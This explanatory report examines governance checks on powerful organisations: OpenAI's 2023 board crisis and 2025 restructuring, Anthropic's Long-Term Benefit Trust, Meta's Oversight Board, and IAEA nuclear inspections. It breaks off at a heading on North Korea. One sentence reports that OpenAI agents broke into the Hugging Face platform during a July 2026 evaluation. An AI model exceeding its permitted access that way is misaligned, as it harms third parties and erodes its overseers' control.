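OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive or a fellow director. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which reportedly held a 49% stake in the subsidiary, had no seat on the board.

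Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The outsiders needed one insider's vote for a majority, and Sutskever voted with them.

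No shareholder could vote these directors out, so they had more formal authority than most company boards, but they were poorly informed. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial in *Musk v. Altman* that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued over its turn towards profit, and the case produced much of the sworn evidence about Altman's dismissal.

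### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered the board's work. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying "There's been an evil coup".

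Investors had no vote, but they spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Fortune (2023) warned that their stakes could become worthless if Altman and Brockman went elsewhere. Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, also tried to rehire the two men.

Sutskever later testified that the directors had considered a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. The deal might have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Rocket Drew of The Information reported from the testimony that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement". Sutskever did not want the merger, and it never happened.

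By Sunday night the talks about reinstating Altman had failed. Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Early on Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

The staff letter began to circulate the same day. The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and demanded that they resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. They warned that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. Sutskever also signed, and publicly said he regretted taking part in the dismissal.

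Published counts of the signatures differ mainly because people kept signing all day. Fortune's early figure was over 500 out of about 700 employees. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put the number at 738 out of around 770 by 5:10 pm Eastern time. The latest and probably best figure is 747 of 770 by the end of Monday, from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That is 97%, the share Michigan Public (2023) also gave. The Associated Press saw a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), so the exact number is slightly uncertain.

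The three outside directors held out until late on Tuesday 21 November, when they agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined. The new arrangement became official on 29 November, according to Fortune (2023). The old board got some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

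### Why the threat to leave worked

Barnard noted that any employee can quit. One engineer's resignation rarely changes a board's mind, but the departure of 747 employees could have left OpenAI's board without a functioning company. Dismissal, the board's usual sanction, could not deter them because they were already offering to leave.

In the extended version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a disobedient agent carries on as before, so an informed principal loses nothing by giving an order. If the agent instead leaves and the principal ends up with nothing, the order is worth qB on average, where q is again the chance that the agent obeys. Leaving the agent alone is still worth 0.48B with the earlier figures, so the order is worth giving only if q is above 48%.

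A board that doesn't mind losing the company is harder to threaten. The signatories wrote that the directors had told executives that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Suppose that closing the company would be worth 0.3B to such a board. The order is then worth qB + (1 − q)0.3B, which exceeds 0.48B once q passes about 26%. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, many of them would have continued OpenAI's research inside an ordinary company, where the nonprofit had no authority. For directors worried about AI safety, that could be worse than leaving Altman in place.

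The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was believable. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and supplied the computers OpenAI trained them on, and one of its executives publicly promised to match the employees' pay. Employees told Business Insider that December that few of them had wanted to work there, but the threat only had to convince the directors, who had little time to test it.

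The staff also had a financial reason to want OpenAI intact and Altman back in charge. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. A wave of resignations would probably have ruined that sale, and a long fight between the board and investors might have too. Threatening to resign could save the sale if the board gave in before anyone had to leave. Some investors may have helped organise the threat, since Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

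Whether it made sense to stay depended on what everyone else did. Imagine an employee whose shares are worth $2 million if the company holds together but only $200,000 if most colleagues leave, and suppose that moving to Microsoft is worth $1 million. If p is the chance that most colleagues leave, staying is worth, in millions of dollars,

2(1 − p) + 0.2p = 2 − 1.8p

and leaving is better once p exceeds about 56%. These figures are invented, but they show how people who would all rather stay together can still end up leaving, much as depositors empty a sound bank because they expect others to do so. The growing list of signatures raised everybody's estimate of p at once, so the coordination that Basu uses to explain obedience worked here against the people with formal authority. The research scientist Noam Brown, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted, wrote on Monday that without Altman and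 Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

### The board's silence about its reasons

The directors had more evidence than they made public. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, with screenshots that came largely from Murati. Toner testified that Sutskever's concerns started the process and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than one decisive incident. McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

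Most of this became public only in 2025 and 2026. In November 2023 employees had only the board's phrase about candour and Altman and Brockman's account of a coup. Employees accused the board of acting in bad faith and giving no evidence, as Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported. Even Shear, the board's appointee, threatened to resign unless it produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

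The silence made it harder for anyone to take the board's side. An employee who privately distrusted Altman could not tell how many colleagues agreed, and had no public charge to defend to those who disagreed. Murati was in an awkward position because she had supplied some of the evidence against Altman and was now working for his return. Publishing the memo would have exposed her role.

Publication might not have saved the board either, because a hostile staff and its lawyers would have quickly found the gaps in the evidence. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that much of what he knew was second-hand, and said the experience had taught him how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. The memo had suggested that the directors speak to several managers, but he didn't know whether they had.

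### Could the board have won?

In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments therefore need to regulate AI companies. OpenAI's circumstances support their argument. The nonprofit's board was supposed to put its mission above profit, but the company relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and on employees whose shares gave them a financial interest in its commercial success. Days after Altman's return, Fortune (2023) described the company as under Microsoft's "de-facto control".

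That description probably gives Microsoft too much credit for the outcome. Microsoft hired Altman only after the board had refused to take him back. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that, while the staff were signing their letter, Microsoft signalled that it would not oppose his return to OpenAI. The staff still had to make the threat themselves, though Microsoft made it credible. One failure also cannot prove that every board in this position would fail.

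Sutskever blamed a rushed process and an inexperienced board, according to TBPN Digest's *Ilya Sutskever's deposition reveals OpenAI coup was 'rushed'* (2025). He at least had time to prepare, since he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet the directors had no case ready to publish and had not won over Microsoft or the senior managers. They also had not found a successor who would stand by the decision, since Murati tried to undo it and Shear made his support conditional.

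WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal for the new board, found in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The new board was hardly a neutral client, since it owed its existence to the settlement. But the finding that the directors were surprised is easy to believe, because their lack of preparation makes little sense otherwise.

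Toner defended the secrecy in a 2024 podcast, saying that the directors told almost nobody beforehand because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. Any board that wants to remove a popular chief executive faces this serious difficulty, since anyone it approaches for support might tell him. This reason justifies the secrecy before Friday better than the silence afterwards, when Altman already knew.

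The staff could be seen as a legitimate check on four directors who answered to nobody. They knew the company well, and many had reason to fear that an unexplained decision would destroy years of work. But they had not seen the evidence, and many stood to make a lot of money from the share sale. The nonprofit existed to protect people outside the company, who had no say in the letter. The threat to quit would have worked even against a fully justified dismissal, because it depended on how many people signed, not on what Altman had done.

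The board seems to have lost so quickly mainly because it was poorly prepared. A well-prepared board might still have lost, because the employees would still have had their shares and Microsoft would still have wanted to hire them. But if the board had published its reasons for firing Altman and had a committed successor, the staff might have divided, and a threat to quit from half of them would have been much weaker.

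The trial did not settle the matter, since Musk's claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. The jury sided with OpenAI in an advisory verdict, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, dismissing the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Sutskever, who estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, told the court that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure".

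### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

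OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This rule extends to decisions by the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board. The committee oversees and reviews OpenAI's technology and can stop the release of a new product, according to a statement by the Delaware attorney general reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

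Delaware's conditions partly address the problem of a badly informed board. The Foundation gets access to the company's models, tools and employees, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

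These conditions give the Foundation better access than the 2023 board had. The Foundation may also be able to rely on an attorney general for enforcement, because an attorney general can take a broken promise to court. The power to stop a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because employees can comply by delaying a product and don't have to accept a new boss. More of them are likely to find such an order within what Simon called their area of acceptance.

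The same employees could still threaten to leave if the committee blocked a release, particularly if the delay reduced the value of their shares. The boards also overlap, and Taylor was chairing both when he testified in May 2026, so the committee's chair may have to oppose colleagues who help run the company. Harm can also occur before a release, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

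It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever blocked anything. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until OpenAI had dealt with particular risks, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. A critic named Weissman, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, so it does little to weaken the criticism.

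The conditions could also change. One expert told Fortune (2026) that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic wrote that the trust's design should insulate its five trustees from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Kingston, a business ethics scholar, their appointees first became a majority of the board on 14 April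 2026.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and rearranged its voting rights to do so. The company described five classes of shares in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explain how they divide control:

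| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
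| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

After the offering, the trust kept its right to choose a majority of the board, four of seven seats, although one of the four requires an additional approval. The general vote fills the other three, so the founders control those.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions, mainly through the directors it elects and can remove. To replace a chief executive, the trustees would need their directors to vote for it, and the directors would then need managers and staff to accept the result.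 The trust adds a layer above the board, but the board would still depend on staff cooperation, and OpenAI's directors failed without it.

An oversight body can even lose its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, whom the board was supposed to supervise, could break a tie.

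The trust's protection also depends on who can change its powers. Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. According to Longterm Wiki, an older charter included one such route, which required 85% of the voting power. Fortune called investors' ability to end the arrangement a "kill switch" in its report on a paper that still judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's. According to loops, the charter no longer contained a way for shareholders to override the trust by October 2026. Any such mechanism was presumably in the trust agreement, which is not public.

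The offering created another way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can do so together. If so, Anthropic's leaders and staff could defeat the trust by voting, much as the same two groups defeated OpenAI's board when employees threatened to resign. Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may well defend that mission better than investors would. But the arrangement gives the trust little protection in a dispute with the founders, particularly if the staff side with them.

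The trust may grow stronger over time. The founders' special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them left in their jointly owned company, while the trust's share does not expire. The trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, they must give notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, whose members include the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

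Investors without votes can still have influence, as Microsoft did in 2023. Amazon and Google both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before extra shares slightly reduced both figures. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights over some of Anthropic's financing, but that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, a supplier could also offer the founders somewhere else to work.

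The trustees have used their right to appoint directors, but there is no publicly known case of them removing one, or of the directors they appointed overruling Anthropic's chief executive. They may have had no reason to, or they may have avoided a fight that the founders and staff could win.

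## Meta's Oversight Board: binding rulings on single posts, advice on everything else

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but when they used it, the staff made them reverse the decision. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has given its Oversight Board much narrower authority. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove particular posts, and it reports that Meta has kept its promise to comply.

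Facebook, now Meta, announced the Board in 2018. According to the Board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people were angry at the time about both the hate speech Facebook left up and the political posts it took down. Some people inside the company also thought executives should not make such decisions alone. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and now has 21 members from around the world.

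### What the charter makes binding

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) lets it instruct Meta to leave up or remove a piece of content. The board can also reverse Meta's labels, such as one that puts a graphic picture behind a warning screen. Meta promises to carry out these decisions promptly, but the charter sets no penalty for breaking the promise, and only Meta's staff can restore or remove a post.

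Meta does not have to carry out a decision if doing so could violate the law. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), before a post goes back up, Meta's lawyers check whether any law requires the company to block it. The Board cannot hear some cases, for example where a post is a crime in a country connected with it and a decision to allow the post could make Meta criminally liable. Meta makes that assessment but has to give the Board its reasons.

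A ruling covers one post, but thousands of copies of the same picture may exist. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its software removes every copy it finds. In a 2022 case from Colombia, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to one of these banks, so the software wrongly removed copies of it too. Under the charter, Meta will analyse whether it is "technically and operationally feasible" to apply a ruling to identical content in a parallel context. Meta judges what is feasible, so a ruling is certain to reach only the post in the case. Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021) places this analysis after action on that post, which has a seven-day deadline.

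The Board can include recommendations about Meta's rules and systems in a ruling, and Meta can ask the Board for a general opinion on a policy. Meta must respond publicly to recommendations within 60 days, but may reject them.

### From an appeal to a restored post

Under the current bylaws, a case passes through these steps:

1. A user appeals to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision and the post is eligible, the user has 15 days to appeal to the Board.
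2. The Board's staff prepare cases for a committee of Board members, which has up to 90 days to choose which ones to hear.
3. Meta's staff supply the post, its history and the reasons for the company's decision.
4. A panel of five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, votes and drafts a ruling. The whole Board can send the draft to a new panel by majority vote.
5. The Board publishes the ruling, ideally within 90 days of announcing the case.
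6. Meta's staff restore or remove the post within seven days and notify the user.

Meta sometimes reverses a removal long before the Board rules on it. In 2022 the Board took up a case about a post that Meta had removed as praise for a dangerous organisation. The post was about a news article in which a Taliban spokesperson said that schools for women and girls would reopen. According to the Oversight Board's decision, Meta reviewed the post again because the Board had selected the case, and concluded that its rules allowed such reporting. Meta restored the post on 25 February 2022 and cancelled the penalties against the page and its administrator. The Board later overturned the original removal, though the post was already back up.

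The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* lists 65 decisions for that year, 32 of them standard, 2 expedited and 31 summary. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that summary decisions are for cases in which Meta changes its mind after the Board has picked them. Meta therefore already agreed with the result in nearly half of the year's decisions. That makes Meta's record of compliance less impressive, although many of those users would probably not have got their posts back if the Board had not asked about them.

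Other rulings go against Meta's judgment. Meta had chosen to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, but the Oversight Board ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) that Meta must remove it because it contained hate speech against refugees. Bell reported that September, in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026), that the Board had also asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report. Only the removal is binding, so Meta can leave its rules on deepfakes as they are.

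### Counting the recommendations

Users sent the Board 558,227 appeals in 2024, and Meta referred another eight cases. The Board issued about one decision for every 8,600 cases submitted, so it can help most users only by persuading Meta to change its rules and systems, on which the Board's views are advisory.

A committee of Board members, supported by the Board's data staff, tracks what becomes of this advice. It had made 317 recommendations by the time of the annual report, which gives these figures for 18 August 2025:

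| Status, as judged by the Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

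In the table, only 19% of the Board's recommendations had published proof of full implementation, or 34% with partial cases included. These figures do not support the statement in the Board's five-year report that Meta has "implemented 75%" of its recommendations. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74%, but describes it more carefully as the share that Meta has implemented, is working on or describes as existing practice.

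The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* has a separate category, "partial", for recommendations where published information shows Meta doing some of what the Board asked. Meta's own count has no separate category for these, because its *Oversight Board recommendations* defines "complete" as full or partial implementation "in line with our response". Meta can therefore agree to half of a recommendation, carry out that half and record the recommendation as complete. It had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

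Even a fully implemented recommendation can change little in practice. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to create a framework for measuring how well it protects elections, and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had created one, with eight "pillars". In October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still published only totals, such as the number of accounts removed, and nothing that would show how well its enforcement worked (Oversight Board, 2026).

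Some of the advice has had measurable effects. Meta used to remove many posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") to people it had designated as dangerous, and the word led to more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice on it, the Board's data team found that among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose 19.5%. The team compared the months before and after the change without a control group, so events in the Middle East could account for part of the rise. Still, this one opinion probably affected far more posts than all of that year's binding rulings.

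### What Meta left out about cross-check

Cross-check is a Meta programme that gives posts from prominent accounts extra review before the company removes them. In 2021, while the Board was reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, the company mentioned the programme only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. A whistleblower's documents then showed that cross-check was much larger than Facebook had suggested. That October the Board complained publicly that the company had not been "fully forthcoming".

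The Board could not search Meta's files, and its rules still do not let it. Meta must supply a basic file on each case, but it can refuse further requests if it decides the information is not reasonably required, or for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons. In its five-year report, the Board concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

After cross-check became public, the Board obtained a detailed account of it. Meta admitted to "a lack of governance" that had let some users escape enforcement. Posts by prominent users could stay up for weeks or months awaiting review, which was when most people would see them. The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta changed how it draws up the list of protected accounts. According to Meta's own figures, which may well reflect a real improvement, resolving 90% of the tasks in the review queues took 96% less time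 in the first half of 2023 than in the previous six months.

The Board asked about cross-check again in October 2026, after Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal and for restrictions on the Brazilian president's advertising accounts. The Board said it was still unclear why cross-check had not covered the No Kings accounts.

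An ordinary case would have been too slow to help before the vote, since choosing and deciding it can take about six months. An expedited case takes at most 30 days, but Meta has to request or consent to it.

### The rule changes of January 2025

Meta can also change the rules the Board applies. In January 2025 it loosened its hate speech rules and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. It replaced the programme's professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts.

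The Board had no power to stop this. Its charter requires it to judge posts by Meta's own policies and values, with particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. It can interpret a rule generously or strictly, and criticise it, but it cannot strike the rule down as a constitutional court might.

In April 2025, the Board rebuked Meta over its policy overhaul and made 17 recommendations. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that the Board wanted Meta to assess whether the changes would have "uneven consequences globally", especially in countries in crisis, and to publish results on Community Notes every six months. Paolo Carozza, a Board co-chair, saw no sign that Meta had lost interest in working with the Board.

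Meta later asked for the Board's opinion on expanding Community Notes to other countries. In March 2026 the Board suggested that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checkers, according to finanzen.at's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026). By September Meta was planning to test them in 16 Latin American countries. The Board saw benefits for free expression but again warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten.de's *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026). The advice may have influenced how Meta designed the tests but did not prevent them.

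### Money and remit in 2026

Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take back its contributions. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million later, according to the Oversight Board. In 2024 it added $30 million, which was meant to last through 2027. In May 2026 Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the Board running through 2028. The Board did not disclose the amount, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* reported that it was less than half of the previous payment.

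Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites people familiar with the matter who said that Meta may stop funding the Board after 2028. They said Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly this year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. They also said that staff expected layoffs and that Meta was referring fewer cases. One option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to serve other platforms.

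The Board's trustees may not remove members because of their rulings, and Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to take away authority it has already granted. But Meta can end the Board's work without changing any rule by letting its funding run out. Platformer links the possible withdrawal to shifting priorities and the cost of building AI infrastructure, and there is no public evidence that Meta is punishing the Board for a ruling.

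The Board's remit is growing while its budget shrinks. It originally heard only appeals against the removal of posts, but now also hears appeals against decisions to leave them up. It now covers Threads as well as Facebook and Instagram. In 2026 it began a pilot reviewing Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts. It still cannot review private messages or anything on WhatsApp.

### Window dressing, or a promise small enough to keep?

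Critics can fairly argue that the Board makes Meta look accountable while leaving it in control of everything important. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* that moderation on Meta's platforms had "rather gotten worse" since the Board began. That alone doesn't show the Board is useless, since moderation might have become even worse without it. The 2025 rule changes are better evidence for the critics, because they were Meta's most important moderation decision in years and the Board could only comment afterwards.

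The evidence that Meta obeys the binding rulings comes mainly from the Board, which has an interest in seeming effective. But compliance is easy to check, because the rulings are public, Meta has seven days to comply, and the user who appealed can see whether the post is up. If Meta had regularly ignored rulings, users would have noticed, and the Board, which often criticises Meta, would have had good reason to say so.

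Meta has little reason to refuse the board's rulings on single posts. Suppose the bad publicity from openly breaking its promise would hurt the company 100 times as much as restoring a post, and rewriting a rule that affects billions of posts would hurt it 500 times as much. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are at all similar, Meta will restore the post and would refuse to rewrite the rule even if the charter made that binding too. After one open refusal, the next would draw less bad publicity, so Meta would also be more likely to refuse rulings on single posts.

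The charter's drafters kept the binding orders within what Herbert Simon would call Meta's area of acceptance. The exceptions for legal conflicts and for copies that are hard to find exclude many orders that would be burdensome to follow. This is also why the Board can manage without another body to enforce its orders. The labour board and the courts need that help because their orders can place heavy burdens on the losing side.

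The Board found that Meta had mistakenly removed posts about abortion in the United States, and recommended that the company regularly publish the data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement. Those data would have shown whether the mistakes were isolated or systematic, but Meta has not provided them.

The narrow scope of the binding rulings may not fully explain why Meta complies with them. Meta also follows some broad advice, as it did on "shaheed", and it set up the Board partly because it wanted someone else to take responsibility for hard decisions. No one has tried giving a similar board binding power over a platform's rules, so it is uncertain how often a company would refuse to comply. The account pilot is a small step in that direction, since restoring or banning a prominent politician's account can matter far more to Meta than any one post.

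## Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran: inspection that depends on consent

Meta's Oversight Board can rely on the company's consent because Meta gives up little by following its binding rulings. Nuclear inspectors also depend on consent, but they ask governments to open some of their most closely guarded activities. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna linked to the United Nations. They can very accurately measure the uranium a government shows them, but they cannot force their way into a building it has closed.

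### Declarations and inspections under the standard agreement

Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. All its members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Each of these non-nuclear states must also sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The agreements follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153.

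The state first declares its nuclear material and gives the Agency the design of every facility that holds any. Inspectors check that each building matches its design. From then on the operator keeps accounts of what enters and leaves, and the state sends them to Vienna. Inspectors compare these accounts with the operator's own records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. From time to time the operator takes stock, and the Agency works out how much is missing:

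material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 30 kg, ships 20 kg and ends it with 108 kg. The stock is 2 kg short, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap.

The Agency tries to detect quickly when a state diverts enough material for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it sets the threshold at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and aims to detect the loss within a month. But the accounting covers only declared material, so a state's accounts could balance while it builds a bomb using a secret plant that runs on undeclared uranium.

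The special inspection is meant to fill this gap. The Agency can request one if it considers the state's information inadequate, and can ask to see places the state never declared. The state still has to agree to let the inspectors in. If it refuses, the Agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare that access is "essential and urgent", and can then report the state to the UN Security Council. The Agency can itself only stop technical assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend the privileges of membership. For stronger penalties it depends on the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

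The Agency has hardly ever used this power. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992 to examine secret plutonium work under its former dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and North Korea refused one in 1993. The Agency did not demand one in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, although Syria turned down several requests for follow-up visits. Simon's point about restraint probably applies here, since the Agency can do little except ask the Council for help if a state openly refuses a demand.

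### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq was an NPT member with a standard safeguards agreement. About twice a year, inspectors checked the reactor fuel at its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and correctly found none missing. They entered only the few buildings that held declared material. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb. Iraq was also building plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat to separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and later abandoned.

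After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel and build a single bomb, relying on the months between inspections. Allied bombing interrupted the work in January 1991. The Agency learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

In April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its nuclear-weapons programme within 15 days and hand over all material usable in weapons. The inspectors could now visit undeclared sites and remove or destroy what they found. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), designated these sites with the help of other governments' intelligence. The Council kept an economic embargo in force until Iraq complied, and in August it demanded immediate access to any site, record or vehicle.

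Iraq still resisted. In June 1991 guards kept inspectors out of a base near Fallujah. The inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to return documents about the weapons programme. The Council backed the inspectors, and they left with the documents. By early 1994 the Agency had removed Iraq's known stock of weapons-usable material and supervised the demolition of its main weapon-design site.

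These inspectors had far more backing than their predecessors, both to carry out their decisions and to punish violations, but that backing came from the Council. As its members disagreed about the embargo in the later 1990s, Iraq obstructed more inspections. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. In March 2003 the Agency told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and their own searches later found no such programme either. The Agency had good access and was right, but it could not control the governments whose force had secured that access.

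### North Korea and the special inspection of 1993

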